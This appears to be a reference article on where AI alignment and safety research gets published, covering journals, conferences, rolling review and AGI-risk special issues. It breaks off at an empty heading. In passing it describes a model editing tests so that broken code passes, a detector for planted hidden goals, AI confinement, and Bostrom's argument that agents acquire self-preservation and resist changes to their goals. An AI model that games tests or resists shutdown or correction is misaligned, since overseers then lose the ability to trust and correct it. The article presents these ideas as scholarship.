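# Journals and rolling-review outlets for AI alignment and safety research

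## How journals, conferences and rolling review work

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether through accidents, misuse, or operators losing control of a system. Alignment research is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. If a programmer asks a language model for working code and the model edits the tests so that broken code passes, that is a small alignment failure. If a thief gets a model to write malware, that is misuse. Journals have published only a small part of this work. Most of it appears as preprints (papers posted publicly before or without peer review, which is assessment by other experts), machine learning conference papers, or posts on online forums.

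Alignment and safety papers vary widely in kind. Some report experiments in which researchers train a model, or probe a finished one, and measure what it does. Some prove theorems, for instance about when a goal-directed program would let its operators switch it off. Others argue about concepts (such as what it would mean for a model to deceive someone), survey a literature, or analyse a policy such as a licensing rule for AI developers. Someone who can judge one kind of paper may be little help with another. An experimentalist who would notice a missing comparison may overlook a hole in a proof, and a philosopher who sees that an argument uses "goal" in two senses may be unable to tell whether the training run was sound. The founders of the new Alignment journal complain that traditional journals can publish relevant work in fields from mathematics to neuroscience, but often lack familiarity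 with the alignment literature and the problems behind it. The choice of venue therefore matters largely because it determines who will review the paper.

### The four jobs of a journal

Mabe traces four functions of journals to the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society, which Henry Oldenburg launched in 1665: registration (recording who found something first), dissemination, peer review and archiving. The Society's council already reviewed submissions and approved only some of them. Apart from peer review, these functions mostly no longer need a journal, because arXiv, a free online archive of preprints, dates papers, makes them available to everyone and keeps them online. *Background*, a 2019 essay by the mathematics journal publisher MSP, lists dissemination, registration and archiving as "legacy functions".

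The remaining work consists of four jobs. A journal can check whether a paper's result is sound. It can select papers, so that readers with little time know which ones deserve it. It can improve a paper by making the authors revise it in response to criticism. And it can certify that a paper passed review, for people who will never read it, such as hiring committees and funders. MSP calls these jobs validation, filtration, preparation and signaling, and includes copy-editing and typesetting in preparation. A venue can do one of these jobs without another. An editor who accepts every sound paper checks without selecting, a famous conference can certify a paper whose central proof no reviewer has read, and a reviewer can greatly improve a paper that is then rejected.

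MSP counts checking, selecting and certifying as the core jobs of a journal and ranks improvement below them, since authors could get criticism elsewhere. It also argues that journals are indispensable because they combine those core jobs in one institution. MSP is a journal publisher and has an interest in that conclusion. The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment sets out a serious opposing position, that institutions should judge research independently of the journal that published it. If everyone did that, certification by venue would lose most of its point. MSP answers that readers would still need some way to choose what to read, and that a journal's reputation, though only a rough average over its past articles, is a better guide than the other shortcuts. That seems right for selection, but the argument is weaker for certification, because the people relying on the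 average are deciding someone's career and could take the time to read the paper.

### A traditional journal

Suppose two researchers train language models to pursue a hidden goal and build a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify whether the model has such a goal. The detector classifies 90 of 100 test models correctly. In an appendix, the researchers prove an upper limit on its error rate under certain assumptions. They post a preprint and send the paper to a journal.

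Researchers can submit a paper to a journal on any day of the year, but to only one journal at a time. An editor, usually an academic in the field, reads the paper first and may reject it without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. Editors usually do this because the paper is outside the journal's scope or clearly below its standard. A safety paper is at particular risk if the editor has never come across the problem it addresses.

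If the editor decides to proceed, they invite reviewers (also called referees), typically two or three. The editor can choose reviewers to suit the paper, such as someone who studies the internals of language models and a statistician for the appendix. Most journals don't pay reviewers, which MSP attributes partly to a shared understanding that reviewing is part of being a scholar. But because reviewers have no obligation to the editor, they can also decline, or accept and then take four months.

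Eventually the reports come back. One reviewer wants to see the experiment on models from a different developer. The statistician notices that the proof treats the 100 test models as independent, although the researchers trained all of them from the same starting point. The editor can accept or reject the paper immediately, but a favorable decision at this stage is usually a request for "minor" or "major" revision. The researchers run the new experiment, repair the proof, and return the paper with a letter that answers the reviewers point by point. The same reviewers normally read the new version. A second round may follow, and sometimes a third.

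Much of the argument in those rounds is about how much the paper may claim. *Changes in the value chain* (Roosendaal, Geurts and Van der Vet, 2002) takes up an earlier writer's description of peer review as a negotiation over the level of the claim, in which a higher claim gives the article higher status but makes the negotiation harder. For example, researchers may want to write that they can detect hidden goals in language models, while the reviewers may insist on something like "goals that we planted by this method, in models of this size". The difference can matter a great deal in safety research, because a company or a regulator might act on the broad claim.

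When the reviewers have no serious objections left, the editor accepts the paper and the journal publishes it as the permanent version of record. This is archival publication, so the researchers cannot publish the same work in another archival venue. Preprints do not count as archival, so the preprint can usually stay online. Journal review does more to improve a paper than any other common route, and it gives the editor the most freedom to find the right reviewers. It is also slow and has no fixed deadlines. The Alignment journal's founders chose the journal form but still list slowness, expense and conservatism as its classic problems.

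### A machine learning conference

In machine learning, a full-length, peer-reviewed conference paper is usually the archival publication, whereas in many sciences a conference talk previews a later journal article. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest machine learning conferences. For its December 2026 meeting, NeurIPS set May 6 as the deadline for full papers, July 22 for the release of reviews and September 24 for decisions, about twenty weeks after the submission deadline.

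NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text in its main track, plus references and appendices, so the detector paper's proof goes into the appendix. Review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers are not told each other's identities. The researchers must therefore remove their names from the paper and code, or the organisers will reject the paper without review. They may leave up a preprint with their names on it. NeurIPS says it allows this so that authors can have a public date stamp, and it tells reviewers not to search for the preprint, to keep the review fair. Reviewers may still already know who wrote a much-discussed preprint. While the paper is under review at NeurIPS, the researchers may not submit it to a journal or any other archival venue, but they may present it at a workshop that publishes no archival record.

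Because all the papers arrive at once, the organisers can recruit reviewers from among the people who submitted them. At NeurIPS, authors who also review cannot see the reviews of their own paper until they have handed in the ones they owe, except in the last two days of the reply period, and gross negligence can get their own submissions rejected. NeurIPS relies on this arrangement because of its size. According to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 papers that year, for 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, whose role is roughly that of a journal editor. Each area chair had about thirteen papers on average, and software does much of the matching of reviewers to papers. The chairs concede that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers. The expert communities for much of alignment research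 are still forming, and the chairs also concede that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics at that stage.

On July 22 the researchers read their reviews. NeurIPS lets them reply to each one in up to 10,000 characters. They may report new results but may not upload a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. They then discuss the paper with the reviewers for a week, after which the reviewers and the area chair confer without them. If someone has raised the statistician's objection, the researchers can outline a fix in their reply, but there is no second round in which a reviewer could read the whole corrected paper.

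Conference reviewers may miss an error in a paper's appendix. NeurIPS does not require them to read supplementary material. They rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and a reviewer who did not carefully check the mathematics can still choose 3, "fairly confident". A journal editor who has recruited a statistician to review the appendix is more likely to catch the error, though this is not guaranteed.

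NeurIPS accepts or rejects each paper in September. In 2025 it accepted 5,290 main-track papers, or 24.5%. That rate is normal for the big conferences. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports 4,089 acceptances out of 16,092 submissions, or 25.4%, for CVPR, the main computer vision meeting. The NeurIPS chairs say they accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold, so by their account lack of room does not explain the rate. After acceptance, authors get one more page and NeurIPS expects them to revise in light of the reviews, but the decision has already been made. NeurIPS also publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names. This is a partial form of open review, in which the reports and the discussion are public.

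When a conference rejects a paper, the researchers try the next one. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, scheduled its 2026 decisions for April 30, six days before the NeurIPS deadline. That is enough time to rewrite an introduction but probably not to run a new set of experiments. NeurIPS also tells its reviewers not to seek out earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, because doing so could reveal the authors. The new reviewers therefore mostly work without the ICML reviewers' findings, which are lost unless the authors acted on them.

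At NeurIPS in 2026, authors label their contribution as general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results, and reviewers are supposed to apply the criteria differently to each. Papers that argue a position go to a separate track, and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* forbids switching between tracks after submission. In its first year, 2025, the position track received nearly 700 papers. After withdrawals and early rejections, 496 remained, and the chairs accepted 40 of them, about 8%. A conceptual or policy paper on AI safety can therefore be submitted to NeurIPS as a position paper, but on those figures its chance of acceptance is about a third of an ordinary paper's.

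### Rolling review

Rolling review replaces the single annual deadline with submission on any day or in one of several cycles a year, and reviewers work year-round. Some rolling-review outlets are journals, such as Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), whose rules appear in its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. Others use a central pool of reviewers, and researchers then take the finished reviews to a conference. ACL Rolling Review uses this system for conferences on language processing.

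At a rolling journal, the researchers with the detector paper can submit it as soon as it is ready instead of waiting for May. An action editor picks the reviewers, sends them the paper, and later decides on it or recommends a decision. When the statistician's objection arrives, the researchers can upload a corrected paper while the discussion is still going on, and the reviewers can consider the correction before making their recommendations. This recovers much of the improvement to papers that the conference gives up, without committing anyone to a long series of rounds.

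When a paper goes to a central reviewing pool, the researchers receive reviews and a summary judgement at the end of the cycle. If these are good, they submit the paper to a conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept it. If not, they revise the paper and resubmit it in a later cycle with a list of changes, and it returns to the same reviewers where possible. The first reviewers' work therefore carries over, whereas it is lost when a paper moves from ICML to NeurIPS.

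However, a different submission schedule does not by itself bring different reviewers. TMLR may desk-reject a paper if it lacks reviewers with the right expertise, and this could happen to a philosophical argument about what counts as deception.

The organisers of these venues also disagree about how much outsiders should see. TMLR uses double-blind review but lets anyone read the paper, the reports and the replies, and it credits this openness with better and more constructive reviews. ACL Rolling Review keeps its reviews private, although it runs on a website called OpenReview, as NeurIPS and TMLR do. The Alignment journal's founders think that public discussion makes authors and reviewers less honest and more combative, and that it leaves readers with a meandering exchange. They also object to secret reviews, because readers then learn only whether the paper was accepted. These are organisers'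 reasons for their own designs and not measurements, but the objection to secrecy is hard to dismiss. For example, someone who knows only that a journal accepted the detector paper does not know that the error limit depends on the test models being independent.

A rolling journal also has no meeting, so its papers don't automatically get an audience as conference papers do. Some conferences now let authors present papers that a journal has already accepted. The NeurIPS (2026) Journal Track lists 88 such papers for December 2026: 64 from TMLR, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*.

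## Computer science settles on conferences and argues about it, 2000–2013

Computer scientists once treated conference papers much as other scientists do, as extended abstracts that were supposed to be followed by full versions in journals. Jan van Leeuwen (2012), in *Where to send your paper?*, writes that this expectation no longer held. Conferences had dominated publication in computing since the early 1980s, and most of the journal versions never appeared. Blockeel, Kersting and colleagues (2012), in *A Revised Publication Model for ECML PKDD*, cite an estimate by Jonathan Grudin, a former editor of a journal on human-computer interaction, that at most 15% of the work in that field's highly selective conferences later appeared in a journal.

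This caused trouble with university promotion committees, which counted journal articles. To help, David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman wrote the Computing Research Association memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* (1999). They argued that a conference paper reached print in about seven months, against one to two years for a journal article, and received four or five reviews rather than two or three. They also said that conference authors got to present their work to peers, and that the premier conferences were generally more selective than the premier journals. They conceded that conferences had tight page limits and left little time to polish a paper.

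The three made these claims mainly for experimentalists, people who build a chip or a program and measure how well it works. They noted that theorists had a long tradition of completing and extending their conference papers for journals. This distinction soon got lost, and according to van Leeuwen, people often cite the memo as legitimizing the field's whole publication culture. He adds that conference deadlines help people finish their work, an advantage the memo left out. Authors often send a paper to whichever conference has the nearest deadline.

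According to a blogger's summary of his article *On the future of conferences* (2011), Grudin argues that technology and a professional organization drove computer science's shift to conferences. He rejects the usual explanation that computing moved too fast for journals. He has a point, since physicists were also in a hurry but kept their journals while circulating preprints. Speed may still explain why computer scientists stayed with conferences after the shift.

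### A free journal for machine learning

In October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, then the field's best-established journal, resigned together. Michael Jordan (2001) circulated their letter in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who much later became prominent for their warnings about AI. Unrestricted access to the journal's articles cost universities $1,050 a year and individuals $120, and none of that money went to the authors. The signatories thought these fees kept the papers from a much larger community of researchers who could now be reached over the internet.

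They urged colleagues to submit instead to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which had started in the spring of 2000. JMLR put every article on its website for free, and MIT Press sold a printed edition. Authors kept their copyright and could post their articles on their own pages, as long as they credited JMLR with first publication. The editorial board controlled the content and the website. The editors of a commercial logic programming journal had set a precedent in 1999, when they resigned to join a cheaper journal at Cambridge University Press.

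Robert Holte, the executive editor of *Machine Learning*, replied within a week. In *Machine Learning journal*, Holte (2001) insisted that the journal's articles were universally accessible in electronic form, and pointed to a recent change in the copyright agreement that let authors distribute individual copies to students and colleagues. That was a real concession, though asking an author for a copy is much less convenient than downloading one. The publisher, Kluwer (2001), defended the journal's standing, saying it had been the premier venue for fifteen years, rejected over 55% of submissions, and still published more than 1,300 pages a year.

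Neither side was arguing about conferences. JMLR made its papers free to read but kept traditional journal review, so researchers who preferred conferences for their speed had no new reason to switch to journals.

### The case against conferences, and the replies

The argument about conferences themselves began in 2009 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, computing's main professional society. In May its editor-in-chief, Moshe Vardi, asked why computing was the only discipline "driving on the conference side of the 'publication road'". He worried mainly about peer review. According to Blockeel and colleagues, he thought program committees (the researchers who select a conference's papers) were under such extreme time and workload pressure that their reviewing fell short of careful refereeing.

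Lance Fortnow, a theorist and journal editor, followed in August with *Time for Computer Science to Grow Up* (2009). He argued that conferences had taken over establishing reputations, which journals do in other fields, and had become bad at bringing people together. Researchers spent so much time and money on the meetings where they had papers that they could rarely attend others. Because committees had to reject good work, they favored quick, technical, safe papers over broader and newer ideas. He wanted conferences to meet less often, accept every reasonable paper for presentation, and stop publishing proceedings.

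Fortnow's evidence included the claim that nearly half of the papers that won the Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science, were initially rejected by the top theory conferences or never appeared there. The first reader to comment on his blog asked where the figure came from, since past rejections are much harder to check than where a paper appeared. Even if the figure is right, it combines papers the conferences rejected with papers that were never submitted to them.

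Other readers of the blog objected to the remedy. One asked why researchers who could barely afford conferences when their careers depended on them would pay to attend just to see colleagues. Several said that a two-year wait for a journal was unacceptable. Jano van Hemert similarly complained in a letter to *Communications* that most computing journals took at least a year to decide on a paper, while editors in other fields took weeks or even days.

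Vardi (2010), in *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research*, largely accepted this. He admitted that he had only anecdotal evidence but called the journals' delays unacceptable. He said electronic publishing could mostly eliminate the wait between acceptance and print, but the wait for a decision was the researchers' own fault. They were the editors and referees, and they took those roles less seriously than serving on a program committee. One of Fortnow's readers had already admitted to treating journal reviews this way, since conference reviews have strict deadlines and journal reviews can always wait a little longer.

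Vardi's diagnosis seems right, but it also shows why urging referees to work faster was unlikely to succeed. Journals were slow because they had little prestige, which was partly a result of their slowness. One prompt referee would help one author but change nothing else. Length also limits how fast some papers can be reviewed. Another reader pointed out that a conference paper ran to about 8 pages while a journal paper often ran to 30 or 50, and someone has to check all of them.

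Another defense of conferences was that they had become the better venues. *Roots of publication delay*, a letter answering Vardi by a veteran of the Association's publishing work, argued that the premier conferences now had lower acceptance rates and higher citation rates than the corresponding journals, and that people from other fields accepted this case when they sat on promotion councils. Citations are some evidence that people found the papers useful. Acceptance rates are much weaker evidence, since a conference can reject most of its submissions and still choose badly. Blockeel and colleagues cite a count by the database researcher Jeffrey Naughton, who found that of 350 papers submitted to the database conference SIGMOD in 2010, one received a recommendation to accept from every reviewer and four had an average score of "accept". The outcome for nearly all the others must have depended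 a lot on who reviewed them.

The memo's comparison of review counts does not settle this either. One of Fortnow's readers compared it to claiming that water adds more flavor to soup than garlic does, because there is more water. Boaz Barak's later *Computer Science Should Stay Young* defends conferences better. Barak shared many of the critics' goals, but he had never heard a reviewer complain that a tight conference schedule kept them from spending more time refereeing. So giving reviewers more months might not produce more careful reviews. That is a good answer to the complaint about time pressure, but not to the case for hand-picked referees and further rounds of revision.

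In *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination*, Joseph Halpern and David Parkes (2011) proposed that authors put every paper on a public archive immediately and that journals certify the ones that deserved it. They agreed that in many parts of computer science a leading conference already certified a paper as well as a leading journal did. They made an exception for theory, because conference reviewers rarely check proofs as thoroughly as journal reviewers do, and they worried about work that crosses fields. Some leading biology journals refused papers that had already appeared at computational biology conferences, so researchers who followed computer science's custom of publishing at conferences could lose the chance to reach biologists. As a way to speed up journals, they cited an economics journal whose authors either promised to review two papers, each within 21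 days, or paid $350. The penalty for a late review was $200.

In November 2012, Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany, held a workshop on the dispute. Vardi, Fortnow and Grudin attended, along with people from Springer and Elsevier. The organizers' summary, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Publication Culture in Computing Research* (2012), says that despite the public argument, the community seemed no closer to agreeing on whether anything had to change, let alone how. Mehlhorn, Vardi and Herbstritt (2013), in *Publication Culture in Computing Research (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 12452)*, report that the participants identified the roots of the main problems, discussed possible solutions and planned a manifesto. Van Leeuwen, who also took part, wanted journals to referee papers within two or three months and conferences to go back to publishing extended abstracts. He also asked for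 a successor to the 1999 memo. The argument resumed in the 2020s, when submissions had grown far beyond the levels that these participants complained about.

### Databases turn a conference into a journal

Meanwhile, the database conference VLDB (Very Large Data Bases) had stopped taking submissions directly. By 2011, according to Halpern and Parkes, an author who wanted to speak there had to submit to a journal, the *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment* (PVLDB). The journal took papers throughout the year and guaranteed reviews within two months. Reviewers could ask for a revision and then check it, and an editor checked the final version. If the journal accepted a paper by a given date, the author got a slot at the next conference.

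PVLDB kept most of what people liked about conferences, including a quick decision and an audience, and added a second round of review. H. V. Jagadish, its founding editor-in-chief, had argued in 2008 that conferences were overloaded partly because authors kept resubmitting rejected papers elsewhere. PVLDB let them revise for the same journal instead. It still had strict page limits, but authors could publish an extended version in another journal.

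Computer graphics had a looser arrangement, in which one of the original reviewers checked papers accepted for the SIGGRAPH conference a second time before they appeared in a journal. Halpern and Parkes thought this was less of an improvement, because the papers still had to meet the conference's deadline and length limit, which made serious revision difficult. From 2012, computational linguists adopted a version of the database field's model with the journal TACL.

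### Why machine learning did not follow

Some machine learning researchers wanted to copy PVLDB. In December 2009, NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS, held a lunchtime debate on how the field should publish, with nine senior researchers on the panel (NIPS, 2009). The problems the organizers listed included a "reviewer crunch" every July and the loss of computational neuroscience work over the years, which they attributed to neuroscientists' different publishing customs.

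John Langford, a machine learning researcher, summarized the discussion the next day in *Future Publication Models @ NIPS* (2009). Fernando Pereira of Google proposed a journal attached to the conference, like VLDB's, which would spread out the reviewing by taking papers at any time. Yann LeCun wanted every paper to go to an open archive first, after which any number of groups could endorse it. Daphne Koller suggested reviewing papers only for correctness, because she considered novelty and interest much more subjective. Zoubin Ghahramani warned that any new system had to seem similar to the old one, or to a journal, to people outside the field, because computer scientists' tenure cases were already hard to justify to other disciplines.

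Pereira's plan would have met Ghahramani's condition, and Langford came to favor a similar one. As a program chair of ICML for 2012, he considered letting authors submit first to an existing journal such as JMLR and then present the accepted paper at the conference, if they had not presented it elsewhere. In *ICML 2011 and the future* he reported that the idea was "too large a change, so it is not happening." He expected such a route to help some papers that fit a conference badly, but never to replace ordinary conference review. ICML's organizers concentrated on conference review itself. According to Léon Bottou's *icml 2009*, they had already split it into two rounds in 2009, rejecting about a quarter of the papers after the first and seeking one to three more reviews for each of the rest.

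Blockeel and colleagues moved ECML PKDD, the European conference on machine learning and data mining, partway toward the VLDB model by designing a journal track for its 2013 meeting. Authors could submit every two weeks, reviewers had four weeks, and the organizers aimed to decide within six to eight. Accepted papers would go to one of two journals, one of which was *Machine Learning*, the journal the forty editors had left. But the organizers kept the ordinary track with its annual deadline. They wrote that fully adopting the VLDB model might be too big a step, since it might require expanding the existing journals or founding new ones.

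Langford's phrase explains little about why the change seemed too large. One likely reason is that VLDB's organizers closed the direct route to their conference, so everyone had to use the journal. With an optional journal route at ICML, authors could still take the familiar path, which already gave them what they needed for a job. Preprint archives had also made waiting for review less painful. LeCun's proposal at NIPS would have gone further in that direction and further reduced the role of journals.

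Safety researchers who later turned to machine learning had to publish on these terms. Once NIPS or ICML had accepted an alignment experiment, researchers could expect little additional credit for a journal version. It also took more work. Journals that accepted extended conference papers at all tended to require substantially more material, which van Leeuwen says people often took to mean at least 30% more. Researchers might then wait a year for a decision on results their colleagues had already read.

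## Special issues on the risks of artificial general intelligence, 2010–2017

Around 2010, most people who worried about advanced AI had no experiments to report, so machine learning conferences suited them poorly. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as humans. Nobody had built such a system, so they could offer only arguments about what it might do and how people could control it. Journal editors would have struggled to name two people qualified to review these papers.

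The philosopher David Chalmers thought the subject had put academics off because it seemed speculative. He said people had mostly discussed it on internet forums, in popular books, and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

A journal can deal with the shortage of reviewers by giving an issue to a guest editor, who recruits authors and reviewers from people they already know. The guest editor also announces a theme, which puts papers on that theme in scope. Between 2012 and 2017, four journals covered AGI risk in guest-edited issues, although one of them included only one paper on it.

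### A consciousness journal debates the singularity

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) discusses an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. If a machine is better than people at designing machines, it can design a better machine than people could, and that machine can design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion"; many later writers called it the singularity. The article appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which suited Chalmers's work but was an unusual place for a forecast about AI.

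Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls that the special issues grew out of a conversation with Chalmers at a party at the end of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had lectured on the singularity. They decided to solicit responses from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others. Awret, as guest editor, received enough to fill two issues, and Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, thanks the contributors for their 26 pieces.

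Awret summarizes Chalmers's argument using three levels of intelligence: AI (human-level), AI+ (greater than human), and AI++ (as far above humans as humans are above ants). Chalmers claims that we will have AI before long (within centuries), that AI+ will follow within decades or years, and that AI++ will follow AI+ just as quickly. He qualifies each claim with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design other intelligent systems.

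He gives two arguments for the claim about AI. The brain is a machine, so we should eventually be able to emulate it, and evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so we should be able to produce it too. To get from AI to AI+, he assumes that we can extend whatever method produces AI, as we might extend a program or a learning procedure. To get from AI+ to AI++, he assumes that every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

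Commentators disputed each of these steps. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain works by computation. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, doubted that the methods could be extended reliably, partly because hardware breakthroughs are unpredictable. Another AI researcher, Igor Aleksander, argued that more intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design.

Aleksander's objection is probably the most serious, because an intelligence explosion depends on gains that compound. Suppose one generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, the next improves on it by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but their total levels off at about 21%.

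The issues also carried some early work on safety. Chalmers distinguished between giving an AI the right values and confining it from outside, for example in a leakproof virtual world. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, devoted a paper to confinement. Francis Heylighen responded to the general idea of confinement by arguing that cutting an AI off from the real world would greatly reduce what it could do. Ben Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers, to delay the singularity until people understood it better. Much of the rest concerned whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer, which was closer to the journal's usual subject.

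### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Vincent Müller edited the May 2012 issue of *Minds and Machines*, which was not about AI risk. His *Introduction* (Müller, 2012) describes the issue as a set of invited papers from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, held in Thessaloniki in October 2011. One contributor explained how to build a robot that feels, and Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, warned against mistaking a first success for progress toward real intelligence. According to the conference's website, PT-AI, the authors had passed two stages of review.

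In one of the papers, *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute defends two theses about how an artificial agent's intelligence relates to its goals. He defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A final goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake.

His *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant system might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

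Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system would not necessarily work out what is right and then do it. He cites David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone without some desire, but his thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. And even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to understand them fully.

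That last reply depends on Bostrom's thin definition of intelligence. A critic who thinks real intelligence includes moral insight could say Bostrom has changed the subject. But the thin definition is the right one for his purpose, which is to predict what powerful systems would do. A system that plans well enough can have a large effect on the world whether or not a philosopher would call it rational.

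He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence the goal they wanted, or one that respected human beings.

If goals can be almost anything, predicting an agent's behavior looks hopeless. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* offers a partial way out. Some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

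- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists later can do more to achieve its goal.
- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent whose final goal changes will probably stop working toward the old one, so it has a reason to prevent the change.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and more information usually lead to better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants.
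- **Resource acquisition.** Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

Even a modest goal can lead to the last of these. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking uses up nothing it cares about and it has nothing better to do.

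The convergence thesis has exceptions too. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises, and one with reliable advisers may not need to become more intelligent. Agents with equally powerful rivals or no easy way to expand may gain little by seizing more resources. Together, though, the theses explain how an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone, because almost any goal that extends into the future gives it some reason to avoid being switched off.

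Bostrom credits the idea of convergence to two 2008 papers by Steve Omohundro, who had called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom disliked the term because nobody would say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing them serves most of people's goals. His article stated the two theses precisely, named them, and set out their exceptions, so later authors could cite a particular claim and argue with it.

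In November the same journal published a second paper from the institute, *Thinking Inside the Box*, in which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined how people might control and use an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. It appeared in an ordinary issue, next to an article on belief contraction in logic (dblp, *Minds and Machines, Volume 22*). So a paper on controlling AGI could get into a journal without a guest editor, at least where the regular editors already handled philosophy of AI.

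### The Oxford conference issue

Müller's next special issue, published in 2014 in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, dealt entirely with risk. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller (2014) explains that the issue came from a conference that the Future of Humanity Institute ran at Oxford in December 2012, with Bostrom and himself as academic organizers. It was held alongside the annual meeting of researchers trying to build AGI, and most of that meeting's roughly 150 participants also attended the risk conference.

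The organizers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. With two keynote talks, that made 13 possible articles. Nine reached Müller in time and passed his further review, which included a plagiarism check.

Omohundro's article gave a popular version of the convergence argument. A chess program built only to win might break into computers or rob banks, because more resources would help it win. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh developed a scheme for comparing predictions about AI and tried it on five famous ones, including one of Omohundro's. The predictions did badly, especially the optimistic ones. Yampolskiy asked how to stop an agent from satisfying its goal through a shortcut that defeats the goal's purpose, such as editing its own score.

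Not all the authors agreed with Bostrom. András Kornai used a version of Kantian ethics to argue that an artificial agent with enough rationality and autonomy would necessarily come to understand what is moral. If that understanding also made the agent act morally, the orthogonality thesis would be false for such agents. Miles Brundage was more pessimistic about machine ethics, arguing that the nature of ethics seriously limits any attempt to give an AI moral rules.

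Müller objected that most proposals for controlling a superintelligence assumed, as Bostrom's theses do, that it would be an agent with goals, when it might not be. He also questioned whether rigorous work was possible yet, and worried that the field's efforts could look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". He published the papers anyway because he thought cautious progress was better than none.

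### A survey in a physics journal

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) appeared as an invited comment in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal associated with the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. It reviews proposals for dealing with AGI risk, dividing them into actions by society, external constraints on an AGI's behavior, and designs that would make an AGI safe from within. The journal also published related work, including an article by Seth Baum on risky emerging technologies.

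MIRI released Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey as a report in 2013, and many readers of the online forum LessWrong had commented on earlier drafts. The forum's announcement, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, recommended the survey, which has more than 250 references, as a guide to the literature. *Physica Scripta* received the manuscript on April 15, 2014, accepted it on November 13 and published it online on December 19, according to the article page.

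Journal publication gave the survey an open-access version of record, though the forum readers probably knew the subject better than most physicists did. Sotala and Yampolskiy then had to maintain that version, and their *Corrigendum* (2015) followed in the same volume.

### The Informatica issue

*Informatica*, a Slovenian computer science journal, published its special issue on superintelligence on December 29, 2017, less than four months after the August 31 deadline in its call for papers. Gams (2017) says in *Editor-in-Chief's Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* that colleagues at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, led him to Yampolskiy. Ryan Carey, Matthijs Maas and Nell Watson then joined as guest editors.

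In *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"*, Carey, Maas and colleagues (2017) justified the issue by noting that while some of this research fitted computer science, political science or philosophy, the most important work often crossed all of them and had "no natural home". The issue's seven papers support this. For example, Sotala and Lukas Gloor introduced "suffering risks", the possibility of suffering on an astronomical scale, and argued that these might be as severe and as probable as the risk of extinction. They also considered how a superintelligence might cause or relieve such suffering. Their paper would probably have been hard to place in an ordinary computer science journal.

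Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay wrote two of the seven papers. In one, they divided human values into what we share with other mammals, what human cognition adds, and what culture has added since. They argued that an AI given some prior information about this structure might infer a person's values from fewer examples. In the other, they treated computer algebra programs as primitive oracles and drew safety lessons from attempts to combine them with software that checks proofs. Baum, Anthony Barrett and Yampolskiy used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a disaster could happen, to show where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about superintelligence.

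### Who reviewed the papers and who read them

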